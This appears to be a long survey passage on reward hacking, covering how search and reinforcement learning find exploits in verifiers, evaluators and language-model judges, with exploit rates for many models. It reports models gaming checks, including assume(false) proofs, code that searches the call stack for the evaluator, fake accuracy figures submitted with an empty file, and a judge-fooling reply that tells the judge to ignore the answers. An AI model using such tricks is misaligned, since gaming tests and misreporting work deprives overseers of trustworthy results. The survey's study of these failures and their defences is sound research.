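They also used AlphaEvolve to design the probes themselves, trying about 2,500 designs in one run. A probe's measured error depends partly on the random numbers that start its training, and the researchers believe that much of an early improvement came from lucky starts. The final designs did better than the original on new data, but by less than their scores had suggested, which is another example of the optimizer's curse. Averaging the error over several training runs reduces this effect, but would not help with a crash that scores well every time.

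### How one false proof spread

A formal verifier closes the most obvious gap in a test suite by checking a program for every possible input. Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, takes a program, a specification of what the program should do, and a proof, and checks that the program meets the specification. *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) builds a search around Verus, in which a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, translates programs into Verus from Dafny, an older verification language.

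The model first drafts 256 translations of each program. If none passes the verifier, a tree search takes the drafts that are at least valid code and has the model rewrite them with the help of the verifier's error messages. Each draft gets the score

(verified functions − α × errors − β × warnings) / all functions

where α and β set the size of the penalties. Drafts with higher scores receive more rewrites. Translations that pass go into a pool of examples, and later prompts include a random selection from that pool. The model's weights never change.

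AlphaVerus normally screens translations before they enter the pool. In an experiment on 100 programs, Aggarwal and colleagues removed the screening. At first, a single translation passed because it contained the statement assume(false), which developers use temporarily when they debug proofs. The statement makes the verifier assume a falsehood, and because anything follows from a falsehood, the verifier then accepts any program. The model was soon using it in every program, and the number of correct translations levelled off.

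The exploit spread through the reused examples rather than through the tree search. Once the exploiting statement was in the prompt, it became the model's usual answer, though it may have been very rare at the start. If this experiment also drew 256 translations per program, the first round produced 25,600 translations, and a statement that appeared in only one of them had a rate of about 0.004%. A developer who read a few hundred translations beforehand would almost certainly not have seen it.

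Even with the statement banned, the search produced specifications with small gaps, trivial specifications, and rarer debugging statements, including one that permits infinite loops. Krcah and Ofria had the same experience with their evolved creatures and organisms when they repaired one loophole at a time. AlphaVerus has an extra weakness because the model translates the specification as well as the program, and so writes part of its own scorer. If the specification for a function that processes a list doesn't constrain the length of the result, a program that returns an empty list can pass a sound verifier.

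### Programs that looked for their evaluator

*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) describes an exploit that required more knowledge of how software runs. One of the paper's tasks, CloudCast, was to write an algorithm that sends data between cloud providers as cheaply as possible. A program's score was 1/(1 + cost in dollars). The best genuine programs scored about 0.01, meaning a cost of about $99.

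Some programs written by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored above 0.015, equivalent to less than $66. One of them searched the call stack, the record of which functions are running and which functions called them, for functions with names like "sim", "eval" and "runner". It tried to use these functions to score different answers privately before returning the best one.

Whether this is cheating depends on the task. Georgiev and colleagues usually had AlphaEvolve evolve programs that search for good answers themselves, sometimes trying millions of possibilities within a time limit, so scoring candidates inside the program was the intended method. In CloudCast, the program was supposed to be an algorithm that works from the information it receives, and one that uses the evaluator is useless wherever the evaluator isn't running.

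Access to the evaluation code may matter as much as the model's knowledge. Ishibashi and colleagues used two systems to run the circle-packing task described earlier, both using GPT-5.2-codex and neither checking for exploits. In their own system, Vesper, the model works as a coding agent that can read files, run the evaluation and correct its program before submitting it. In OpenEvolve, the model has no file access and writes each program in a single reply.

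| System | Model | Programs per run | Highest score recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vesper | GPT-5.2-codex | 452 | above 10 billion |
| Vesper | GPT-5.1-codex-mini | 110 | 2.636 |
| OpenEvolve | GPT-5.2-codex | 1,510 | 2.541 |

The best valid score is about 2.636, so only the first row shows an impossible result. OpenEvolve produced more than three times as many programs with the same model and recorded no score above that limit. This fits the third view, that a language model's exploits should depend on what it can find out about the scorer. But each configuration had only two runs, the systems differ in other ways, and an exploit that scores less than a valid program wouldn't show up in the highest score.

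### Which exploits blind variation could have found

The table sorts this section's exploits by whether random mutation and selection could plausibly have found them. The sorting is a judgment based on each exploit's structure, since nobody ran random mutation against the same evaluators.

| Exploit | Proposer that found it | Could blind variation reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the faulty feature | Random mutation | Yes, in one change |
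| Irregular function that misleads numerical integration | Language model | Yes, if each small change raises the score |
| Attack long enough to crash a server | Language model | Yes, by repeatedly copying text |
| Specification with a condition missing | Language model | Yes, by deleting the condition |
| assume(false) | Language model | Only if its building blocks include the statement |
| List that reports a false length | Language model | Very unlikely, because it needs several linked changes |
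| Searching the call stack for the evaluator | Language model | Very unlikely, for the same reason |

The entry for assume(false) depends on the mutation system. GenProg copies statements from the program it is repairing, so it could not add this one unless the program already contained it. A system that picked from every statement in the language could insert it in a single step. The language model was not limited to the program's own statements, and it had presumably seen this one in human code, or at least something similar in another verification language.

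Exploits found by earlier systems would have been a reasonable guide to the first four exploits in the table, though not to their exact form. The last two needed a proposer that understands how Python programs work. Language-model search still finds numerical accidents like those of the older systems, but it also finds exploits that those systems would almost certainly have missed. Researchers chose which cases to report, so the table doesn't show how common each kind is.

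The two groups need different fixes. The false length and the call-stack search both require the candidate program to run in the same environment as the evaluator. Running the candidate separately, and accepting only plain numbers from it, would block both. It would not affect the irregular function or the overlong attack, because those are ordinary outputs that the evaluator measures badly.

### Exact scores and proofs

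The remedy for the irregular function is to allow only candidates that the evaluator can score exactly. Georgiev and colleagues say they would allow only bounded step functions with steps of fixed width if they tried the problem again, which would turn the integrals into finite sums. Between multiples of the step width, the integral in the numerator changes linearly with t, so its minimum must fall at one of those multiples, and the evaluator can check them all. The same restriction helped AlphaEvolve improve the known bounds on several related problems.

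A search doesn't always need to find an exact solution if a proof can show that one exists. One problem was to fit as many equal spheres as possible around a central one without overlap. Computers store decimals with limited precision, so the search could seldom show that the overlap was exactly zero. Once the total overlap was below about 10⁻²⁰, simple mathematical results were enough to prove that an exact arrangement existed nearby.

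In another problem, the researchers had a second AI system, Deep Think, derive a formula for the size of each promising construction, then compared the formula with the sizes they had computed. For one construction, they also had a third system, AlphaProof, write a proof that a computer could check. The proofs for the four-dimensional constructions were too hard for AlphaProof, and people checked them by hand.

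These methods guarantee that a score is calculated correctly, but not that it measures the right thing. AlphaVerus had a sound verifier and still accepted empty programs when the specification was incomplete.

### Filters, critics and cut-offs

AlphaVerus therefore screens translations in three ways. A list of text patterns catches `assume(false)` and a few similar statements. A language model compares each translation with the original Dafny program and rejects it if the two differ in intent or structure. Finally, AlphaVerus prompts the model to write up to 32 simple programs that try to satisfy the specification without doing the intended task. If any passes the verifier, AlphaVerus discards the translation.

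The last of these uses the model's knowledge of exploits against the search itself. The full system accepted 247 translations from 562 Dafny programs. It also collected 579 examples of a specification with a trivial program that satisfied it, which suggests that incomplete specifications were common. Acceptance doesn't guarantee quality, because a language model did the comparing and a specification can withstand 32 attacks and still have a gap.

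AlphaEvolve's interface similarly uses a critique agent before a search begins. The agent reads the evaluation function and looks for patterns that led to past exploits. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that it was effective at finding common problems early, but that exploits still often emerged during the search. One mathematician said that when a run seemed to be doing well, it was often cheating. The agent can warn about known exploits, but nobody anticipates one like the list type with a false length until it happens.

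Mathematicians also face a conflict between making a score easy to search and making it hard to exploit. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve made little progress because the score rose only when it found a complete solution. The team and the user discussed giving partial credit to solutions that met most of the requirements, with a large penalty for each requirement missed. The user pointed out that the 99% case is very different from the 100% case. Partial credit guides the search, but it also lets selection improve candidates that will never become solutions.

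During Vesper's search, after the evaluator scores a program, a separate agent reads the code and decides whether the program solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs flagged as exploits can't become parents. The agent used GPT-5.1-codex-mini, a cheaper model than the one that wrote most of the exploits.

Removing the flagged programs kept impossible scores out of the results, but it didn't improve the best valid program. Without access to a database of earlier attempts, GPT-5.2-codex reached 2.63599 both with and without the check, once the researchers discarded scores above 3. With access to the database, it reached 2.63110 with the check and 2.63599 without it. Ishibashi and colleagues say that detection helped the stronger model, but these figures don't show a benefit. The checks also used tokens, so the searches produced about a quarter fewer programs. At least on this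 task, exploits in the population did not stop the search from finding good solutions, contrary to the fear that a single exploit would take over the population.

Sakarvadia and colleagues excluded CloudCast programs that scored above a cut-off of 0.015. A cut-off works well when people know the highest score a program can reach without an exploit, as with the proved limit of 0.411 in Georgiev and colleagues' first problem. CloudCast has no proved limit, so the cut-off might exclude a real breakthrough along with the exploits. An exploit that scored 0.012 would not be excluded and would probably look like the best result.

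The timing of a cut-off matters too. The simpler search systems in that study kept the 15 highest-scoring programs and dropped the lowest whenever a new one joined. Sakarvadia and colleagues describe their cut-off as a filter applied after the search. If exploits remained in the population during the run, only higher-scoring programs could displace them, and they could serve as parents until the end. The study also found that the programs in a run became more alike over time and that the quality of the first 15 tended to predict the final result, so an early exploit would be particularly harmful.

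Kramár and colleagues' less technical advice is to start with a short run, compare its results with measures the search isn't optimizing, and find out why the two differ before starting a longer run. This can reveal an exploit without anyone guessing its form in advance. But the extra measures must not share the same flaw. If they had also counted missing responses as successes, the server crashes would have looked like progress on every measure.

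### What the reports leave uncounted

Most of these reports don't give a rate of exploits per candidate. Georgiev and colleagues don't say how many of their programs cheated. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* calls exploits a frequent failure, but doesn't say how many of the 2,300 experiments had them. Kramár and colleagues describe examples without counting them, as do Sakarvadia and colleagues.

Ishibashi and colleagues are the exception. The rates given earlier for the stronger model were 7.8% without the database and 16.6% with it, though their text gives a slightly different figure, 8.2%, for one condition. The checking agent flagged none of the weaker model's roughly 376 programs across four runs. If those programs were independent, that would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8%. The paper doesn't report how often the checking agent was wrong, so even these figures are for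 suspected exploits, not confirmed ones.

Without a count, "common" can mean very different things. Suppose a run generates 5,000 programs and half of all runs produce an exploit. If the programs were independent, the rate per program would be only about 0.014%, less than 1/500 of Vesper's 7.8%. People who run such experiments would still be right to call exploits common. But a developer deciding whether best-of-100 is safe on the same task would reach opposite conclusions from the two rates.

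A count of all exploits can mislead as well, because programs in an evolutionary search inherit code from their parents or copy it from examples. In the unscreened AlphaVerus experiment, the exploit rate per translation rose from perhaps 0.004% to nearly 100% without any change to the model or the verifier. It would be more useful to count new exploits separately from those produced with an exploit already in the prompt. The first count estimates how readily the model produces exploits in independent samples, and the second shows how quickly feedback can multiply them.

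## Language-model judges

Reports on program search rarely count exploits, but researchers can count them quite precisely for language-model judges. Several known exploits of judges are short fixed strings, so researchers can measure how often a judge accepts each one and how often a model writes it. If those two rates predict which exploit a model finds, a developer could forecast exploits without relying on the record of older systems.

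### How researchers found the flaws

Some judges mark a response as correct when it contains no answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe noticing this when a reinforcement learning run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a reference answer. The model in training had stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". They then tried ten such strings on other judges. On a set of general questions, "Thought process:" fooled Llama 3 70B 73% of the time, GPT-4o 29%, OpenAI's o1 3% and Claude 4 Sonnet less than 1%.

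The lone symbol "{" turned up similarly in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, in which Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. When a rule-based checker rejected an answer, a judge they had fine-tuned gave a second opinion. After about 450 rounds of training, the reward rose sharply without a matching improvement in the answers. The model was writing "{" or long stretches of gibberish. In further tests, 13 kinds of empty or misleading answers fooled most of the judges. The exceptions included xVerify, which gives a verdict without writing its reasoning first.

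People designed the third exploit. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted one fixed reply to all 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 picks the better of two answers. Replies that ChatGPT wrote to sound persuasive won less than 1% of comparisons. A handmade reply that imitated the format of the judge's prompt won 76.8%, after an adjustment for length. It contained an instruction to ignore the answers above, a new task, "Output nothing", and two empty answers. The first empty answer was labelled as the reply's own, and the judge tends to pick the first of two identical answers. A random search then varied the reply's opening, keeping the changes that helped, and raised the win rate to 86.5%.

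None of these exploits came from sampling a fixed model and selecting among its answers. A blind search would have found "{" almost at once, because there are only 95 printable ASCII characters, but the language model took hundreds of rounds of training to start using it. Experience with older systems would have led people to expect an exploit like "{", but not that it would take so long to appear.

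### Predicting which exploit a model learns

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether measurements made before training predict which exploit a model learns first. They measured how often each of seven judges accepted each of 14 patterns as the answer to 471 mathematics problems. The patterns included "{", "Thought process:", gibberish and bare claims that the answer is correct. Newer judges were not always safer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted "{" on 85% of problems, though it accepted almost nothing else.

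The model in training was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. To measure each pattern's propensity, they sampled 4,000 answers before a run began. Each training step used 256 answers, so they calculated exposure as

256 × propensity × acceptance rate

This is the number of rewarded exploits to expect per step at the start of training.

Together, the 14 patterns made up only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers, or about one in 9,200. Even a judge that accepted every one would have rewarded only about 0.03 such answers per step. The researchers therefore raised the model's propensity to write the patterns by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. Rotating these shares across three versions of the model varied each pattern's propensity while each judge's acceptance rate stayed the same.

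The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each and used the judge's verdict as the only reward. Twenty-four runs covered every combination of four judges, the three versions of the model, and hard or easy problems. Nine more tested the other three judges on hard problems, and three were controls whose fine-tuning examples contained no patterns. A pattern counted as exploited once the rate of wrong answers that used it and fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

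The model exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. Lyu and colleagues also repeated four runs with one pattern blocked, and ran six more in which only two patterns appeared, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They recorded their predictions before training. The table shows how many times each measure correctly predicted the first pattern the model exploited.

| Measure | 12 main runs with exploitation | 4 runs with a blocked pattern | 6 runs with two patterns |
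|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Acceptance rate alone | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 2 | 4 |

One of the two-pattern runs shows why both factors matter. The model wrote "{" in 2.5% of its answers and the judge accepted it 69% of the time, for an exposure of 4.3. The model wrote "Thought process:" in only 0.7% of its answers, but the judge accepted it 86% of the time, for an exposure of 1.5. The model exploited "{" first, at step 40, but "Thought process:" began to spread at step 50 and had replaced "{" by the end. When most answers in a batch are already exploits, the one that the judge accepts more often has the advantage. Exposure at the start therefore predicts which exploit the model uses first, but not necessarily which one it ends up using.

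Exposure also helps explain an odd result from Huang and colleagues. Their fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the model they built it from, yet only the fine-tuned judge was exploited during training. Lyu and colleagues trained the same three starting models against both judges. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, and the original accepted it on 13%. On hard problems, exploitation occurred in all three runs with the fine-tuned judge and in one of three with the original.

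The perfect score in the main runs is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 12 runs started from only three versions of one small model. Acceptance rates alone also did well at the broader task of separating patterns that a model exploited at some point from those it never exploited. When one pattern of each kind is picked at random, exposure ranks the exploited one higher 97.4% of the time, and acceptance alone does so 93.7% of the time. Ranking patterns by the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did worse than chance.

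### Why exploitation needed hard problems

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, of which the original model solved about 17%. None occurred on easy ones, of which it solved about 76%. The training method, GRPO, compares each answer with seven others to the same problem. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers, each accepted answer affects the model in proportion to

√(7(1 − q)/(8q))

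This is about 1.9 when q = 0.2, which is typical of the hard problems, and about 0.7 when q = 0.65, as on the easy ones. An exploit that fools the judge therefore changes the model much more when most honest attempts fail than when many succeed.

### How well the prior protected the model

The control runs suggest that the prior kept the model from exploiting the judge. None showed exploitation in 300 steps, even with the most vulnerable judge, while all three matching runs with added patterns did. In a separate run with an unaltered model and the fine-tuned judge, only five of 76,800 answers matched any pattern.

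But a few examples were enough to remove that protection. In the two-pattern runs, the pattern that the model exploited first had appeared in only 36 to 40 of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples. The test was also short, at 300 steps. The model that Huang and colleagues trained had no added patterns and still found "{" after about 450 rounds. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty scorers, cites an experiment in which five of ten runs against a judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

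These results are consistent with each other if the prior mainly affects how long an exploit takes to appear. In the main runs, a pattern was rewarded between 234 and 804 times before exploitation rose sharply. At 0.03 rewards per step, reaching even 234 would take about 8,000 steps, although reinforcement would shorten the wait. The larger model may have started with a higher propensity.

### What carries over from training to search

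Exposure also applies to a search over a fixed model, because the search samples from the same distribution as the first training step. With the original Qwen model, a sample of 100 answers would include one of the 14 patterns about 1% of the time, and a sample of 10,000 would include one about 66% of the time.

Unlike training, best-of-n search does not reinforce exploits over time. In the run just described, 1.7% of the model's initial answers were "{" and fooled the judge, which accepted about 21% of all answers. If best-of-n picked at random among accepted answers, it would return "{" roughly 8% of the time. That share would not grow from one problem to the next, whereas in training the exploit spread until it dominated. On easy problems, where judges accept more honest answers, the share would be nearer 3%. Search could therefore return exploits even on problems where training never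 amplified them.

Drawing more answers also raises an exploit's success rate less than the formula for independent draws implies, because many judges always give the same string the same verdict on a given problem. If such a judge accepts "{" on 69% of problems, drawing more copies of "{" will never succeed on the other 31%.

Random errors affect training and search in nearly opposite ways. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage an error does in training depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find and reproduce it. In one experiment they cite, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and a model's accuracy still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% without the flips. In another, a scorer that wrongly rewarded the word "python" left accuracy at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a sound scorer.

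Training can average out random errors over thousands of answers, but a search has to act on the verdicts for one problem. Gupta and Joshi report a judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. If a model is right 10% of the time and the judge's errors are random, keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy from 10% to only about 22%. Most of the accepted answers are still wrong, and sampling more answers doesn't change that.

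### Wrong answers that look right

Lyu and colleagues excluded from their patterns any response that contained real mathematical work. A judge may make most of its mistakes on such responses, as Zhou (2026) found in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered elementary-school mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, and a copy of the same model judged the answers without a reference solution. The model was right 21% of the time, but the judge accepted 72% of its answers, including 65% of the wrong ones. Even before any training, about 72% of the accepted answers, from which a search could choose, were wrong.

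Training the model on the judge's verdicts raised the acceptance rate to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The new mistakes were tidy answers with faulty arithmetic. When three judges from different model families had to agree, they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. The most effective remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before considering the candidate's, which reduced its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to 1.2%. This works only if the judge can solve the problem itself.

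Zhou found the same effect without training, using best-of-n on programming and competition mathematics. This is some of the most direct evidence about search against a judge, and it suggests that an audit limited to strange strings would miss much of the risk.

### Gaia2's verifier

An accurate scorer can also fail when a model trains against it. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) built *Gaia2*, a benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks in simulated phone apps. Its verifier compares each action that changes something with a reference action. Ordinary code checks exact details, such as which email the agent replied to, and a judge compares free text, such as messages. On 450 attempts labelled by people, 99% of those the verifier accepted were successful, compared with 53% of those accepted by a judge alone.

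During reinforcement learning, an agent learned to exploit an early version of the judge. Search tasks only required it to send the user a message with the answer, but it learned to fill the message with increasingly complex code. One task was to find the contact with the most calendar events. The agent's message contained convoluted template commands for counting events but no name, and the judge accepted it. Adding a general check on message style stopped the exploit.

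The exact checks couldn't help on these tasks because the whole answer was free text. The 99% figure also comes from attempts by agents that had not trained against the verifier, so it is weak evidence of how the verifier would hold up against an agent that had. The exploit is hard to classify because its parts come from real programming, which pretraining covers well, but nobody would send such a message to a person.

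### Rewriting for a judge

Judges often give feedback as well as grades, and a model can use that feedback to revise its work. Researchers call it in-context reward hacking when these revisions raise the judge's scores while the quality that people care about stalls or declines. The model's weights don't change, so the effect must come from what is in the prompt.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 revise college application essays five times, with another instance of GPT-3.5 as the judge. The judge's scores rose and then levelled off, while human readers' scores dropped at the last revision. But a judge that was given each essay on its own produced scores close to the human ones, so much of the inflation seems to have come from the conversation rather than the essays. When the writer and the judge were given different numbers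 of earlier drafts, the gap between judge and human scores was no longer statistically significant. A developer could probably avoid much of this problem by grading every draft in a fresh conversation.

Alexander Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, describes a selection loop in which GPT-4 wrote tweets about news stories, GPT-3.5 judged whether each new tweet was more engaging than the previous one, and the winner became the starting point for the next. Engagement scores and toxicity both rose over about ten rounds. Telling GPT-4 to avoid toxic language reduced the rise in toxicity but did not eliminate it. These tweets are not clearly exploits, because they may really have been more engaging. In that case, the judge was right and the objective failed to account for toxicity.

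The two experiments' results also seem to conflict on model size. Inflation was milder with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5 in the essay experiment, while larger Claude 3 models wrote more toxic tweets than smaller ones. But the essay experiment used the same model as writer and judge, so both improved together. The tweet experiment kept GPT-3.5 as the judge while the writer became more capable, which is closer to a strong model searching against a weaker scorer.

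Automatic prompt revision can exploit a judge too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimizer that identified keywords that raised a judge's scores for explanations, then changed the prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of them. The prompt revision that Wahi reported worked similarly. The judge matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories that the researchers used to adjust it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

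### Tree search against a judge

Very few studies have directly tested how a larger search affects a judge's reliability. Besides Zhou's best-of-n results, *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that errors on elementary-school mathematics first fell and then rose as a judge chose from more Llama 3 8B answers.

No published experiment appears to have measured how often tree search exploits a language-model judge, or compared that rate with best-of-n on the same model and judge. *VIDEE* (2025), a text-analysis system, uses Monte Carlo tree search with several such judges, which score complexity, coherence and importance. It grades every new branch and lets a person intervene after each round. Using several judges should reduce random errors, but Zhou's results suggest that the judges may share many of their mistakes.

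The results for best-of-n may not carry over to tree search, because grading each step can change how often an exploit comes up. "Let's solve this problem step by step" is seldom a complete answer in best-of-n, but a tree search that grades unfinished solutions would have to grade that opening at the first step of many problems. A high grade there would do little harm if the search continued to a full solution. It could do much more harm if the search returned whichever node had the highest grade, or used its budget on empty openings instead of branches that had started on the mathematics.

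## Whether reinforcement learning changes the prior that is searched

A pretrained prior can protect a search from exploits only if later training leaves the prior in place. Most models that developers now search have also had reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for passing tests or giving answers that a checker accepted. If this training made exploits more common, best-of-n could still raise their rate at most n-fold, but from a higher starting rate.

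### Two models from one base

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models technical jobs such as cleaning data, tracing faults through server logs and speeding up programs. Each model had a command line, Python and access to files, including some that an honest solution doesn't need. One job was to find certain ID numbers in a large log, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 finished in two steps by copying the numbers from a file that already listed them. Another job was to train a classifier and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checks submissions, saw that it never loads the classifier, and submitted made-up figures with an empty file.

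R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 have the same architecture and pretraining. V3 then learned mainly by imitating example answers, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. If each model's rate were the same on every task, a single draw from R1-Zero would be as likely to contain an exploit as 25 draws from V3 would be to contain at least one.

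Thaman did not test the pretrained network that both models come from, so reinforcement learning may have raised R1-Zero's rate, or imitating good examples may have lowered V3's. Thaman also points out that the two models differ in all of their training after that stage. V3's rates for separate kinds of job range from 0.4% to 0.8%, which is hard to reconcile with about 60 observations per kind, because a single exploit would be more than 1%. The overall difference between the models is too large to be chance, but the breakdown by kind of job adds little.

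Thaman also made harder versions of the jobs, with the same loopholes but longer honest solutions (a median of 23 steps instead of 12). The table shows exploit rates for some of the models.

| Model | Standard jobs | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
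| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

R1-Zero's exploit rate was 23 times V3's on the standard jobs but less than six times V3's on the harder ones, so no single ratio describes the effect of its training. The opportunity to exploit mattered at least as much as training. When Thaman restricted file access and tightened the checks, the average rate across models fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models still completed almost as many jobs.

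Among each company's models, those that rely most on reinforcement learning had higher exploit rates. This pattern depends partly on how Thaman sorted the models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is classed as the reasoning model in the Anthropic pair, but it is also the older model, so the difference between the two could reflect Anthropic reducing exploits over time.

Even when the measured exploit rate is zero, a search that draws many samples may still find an exploit. Thaman's data are compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on standard jobs. At that rate, a hundred draws would include at least one exploit 73% of the time.

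The benchmark's rates include failed exploit attempts and correct answers that a model copied from a file, so they don't exactly measure successful exploits.

### Shortcuts in logic puzzles

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) looked for a less obvious kind of exploit. Each of their 1,000 puzzles describes some trains and marks which ones go east. The model has to find a rule, such as that a train goes east if it has a red car. A simple verifier checks the rule against the same trains, so an answer that just lists the eastbound trains by name also passes.

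To catch these answers, the researchers renamed every train and car and checked each answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. The table gives the number of answers that passed only the first check and the honest accuracy on the hardest quarter of the puzzles.

| Model | Shortcuts | Accuracy, hardest puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 44% |
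| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 13 | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1% |

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained by reinforcement learning with automatic verifiers, but their counts don't fully fit this conclusion. GPT-5 nano alone accounts for nearly three-quarters of the shortcuts, and two of the three Olmo models, which did have this training, used no shortcuts. The researchers also had to presume how OpenAI trained its models.

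None of the eight models without this training took a shortcut, although none solved more than 14% of the hardest puzzles honestly. Being unable to solve a puzzle evidently doesn't make a model list the trains. Olmo 3 took no shortcuts, while Olmo 3.1, which had a longer run of reinforcement learning, took 13. That is a small number, but the two models are more similar than most pairs in this literature.

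Most shortcuts came on the harder puzzles, and their number rose with reasoning effort. At high effort, GPT-5 mini found the real rule in about 250 more puzzles than at low effort, but it also took 83 more shortcuts. The extra compute went into longer reasoning before a single answer, so the result doesn't show what happens when a search samples more answers.

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Helff and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the simple verifier and one with the verifier that renames the trains. With the simple verifier, the score for passing the simple check and the score for real rules rose together until about step 250. After that, the first kept rising while the second levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. No gap appeared with the renaming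 verifier, so reinforcement learning produced the shortcuts only when the verifier rewarded them. There was only one run of each kind, but the starting model and the method were the same, so the verifier is the likely cause.

### Agents in gridworlds

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tests models on text versions of AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles from 2017. One is a boat race in which crossing arrow tiles earns points. GPT-5-mini stepped on and off a single arrow tile instead of going around the track, much as the CoastRunners boat circled in its lagoon. A version of Qwen3 that reasons at length completed laps. It scored 48 on the hidden measure of real progress, while the version without long reasoning scored −9, or 22 when told to complete laps. Companies usually train such reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which may have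 helped this one find the intended solution.

The prompts left out the goal and the rules, so some apparent exploits may be misunderstandings. In one puzzle, the visible reward penalizes taking a short path only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden measure always penalizes it. All four models took the short path whether or not the supervisor was there. A model that was gaming the supervisor would have taken it only when the supervisor was absent. Misunderstanding can also make a model look safe. Qwen3 earned a high safety score for letting itself be switched off because it had mistaken the off switch for an item to collect.

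Çağatan and Zhao then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward. The visible reward rose, but the hidden one did not improve and sometimes fell. This happened at every size, and encouraging the models to explore did not fix it. Çağatan and Zhao think the models' competence was part of the problem, because a model that can earn some points at once settles on that strategy before it has tried the intended one. If so, a good prior can make exploits more likely during training when the easiest source of reward is not the intended task.

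### Rates for frontier models

By mid-2026, exploits had become common enough to distort measurements of what models can do. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. For Sol, the estimate is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success.

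*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reviews models' attempts at cybersecurity tasks. Every model tested sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the task. The rate of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs each, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute saw no clear trend with capability and thinks details of training, including alignment training, shape the rates.

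The same model can have very different rates on different tests. The table combines the institute's figures with figures from three other sources. Prompted by the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI tested whether models go beyond the authorized target on difficult or impossible tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, gives rates on coding problems that nobody can solve honestly. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a METR result on an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark.

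| Model | Test | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cybersecurity tasks | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Difficult or impossible tasks | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Difficult or impossible tasks | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Impossible coding problems | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, told not to hack | 37.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early MirrorCode | about 80% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Cybersecurity tasks | 7.8% |
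| Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible coding problems | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The same, told not to hack | 20% |

Exploit rates are high on impossible tasks because any passing answer has to be an exploit. Those rates are a poor starting point for forecasting search over ordinary tasks. They are more relevant to evolutionary program search, where nobody knows in advance whether a better program exists.

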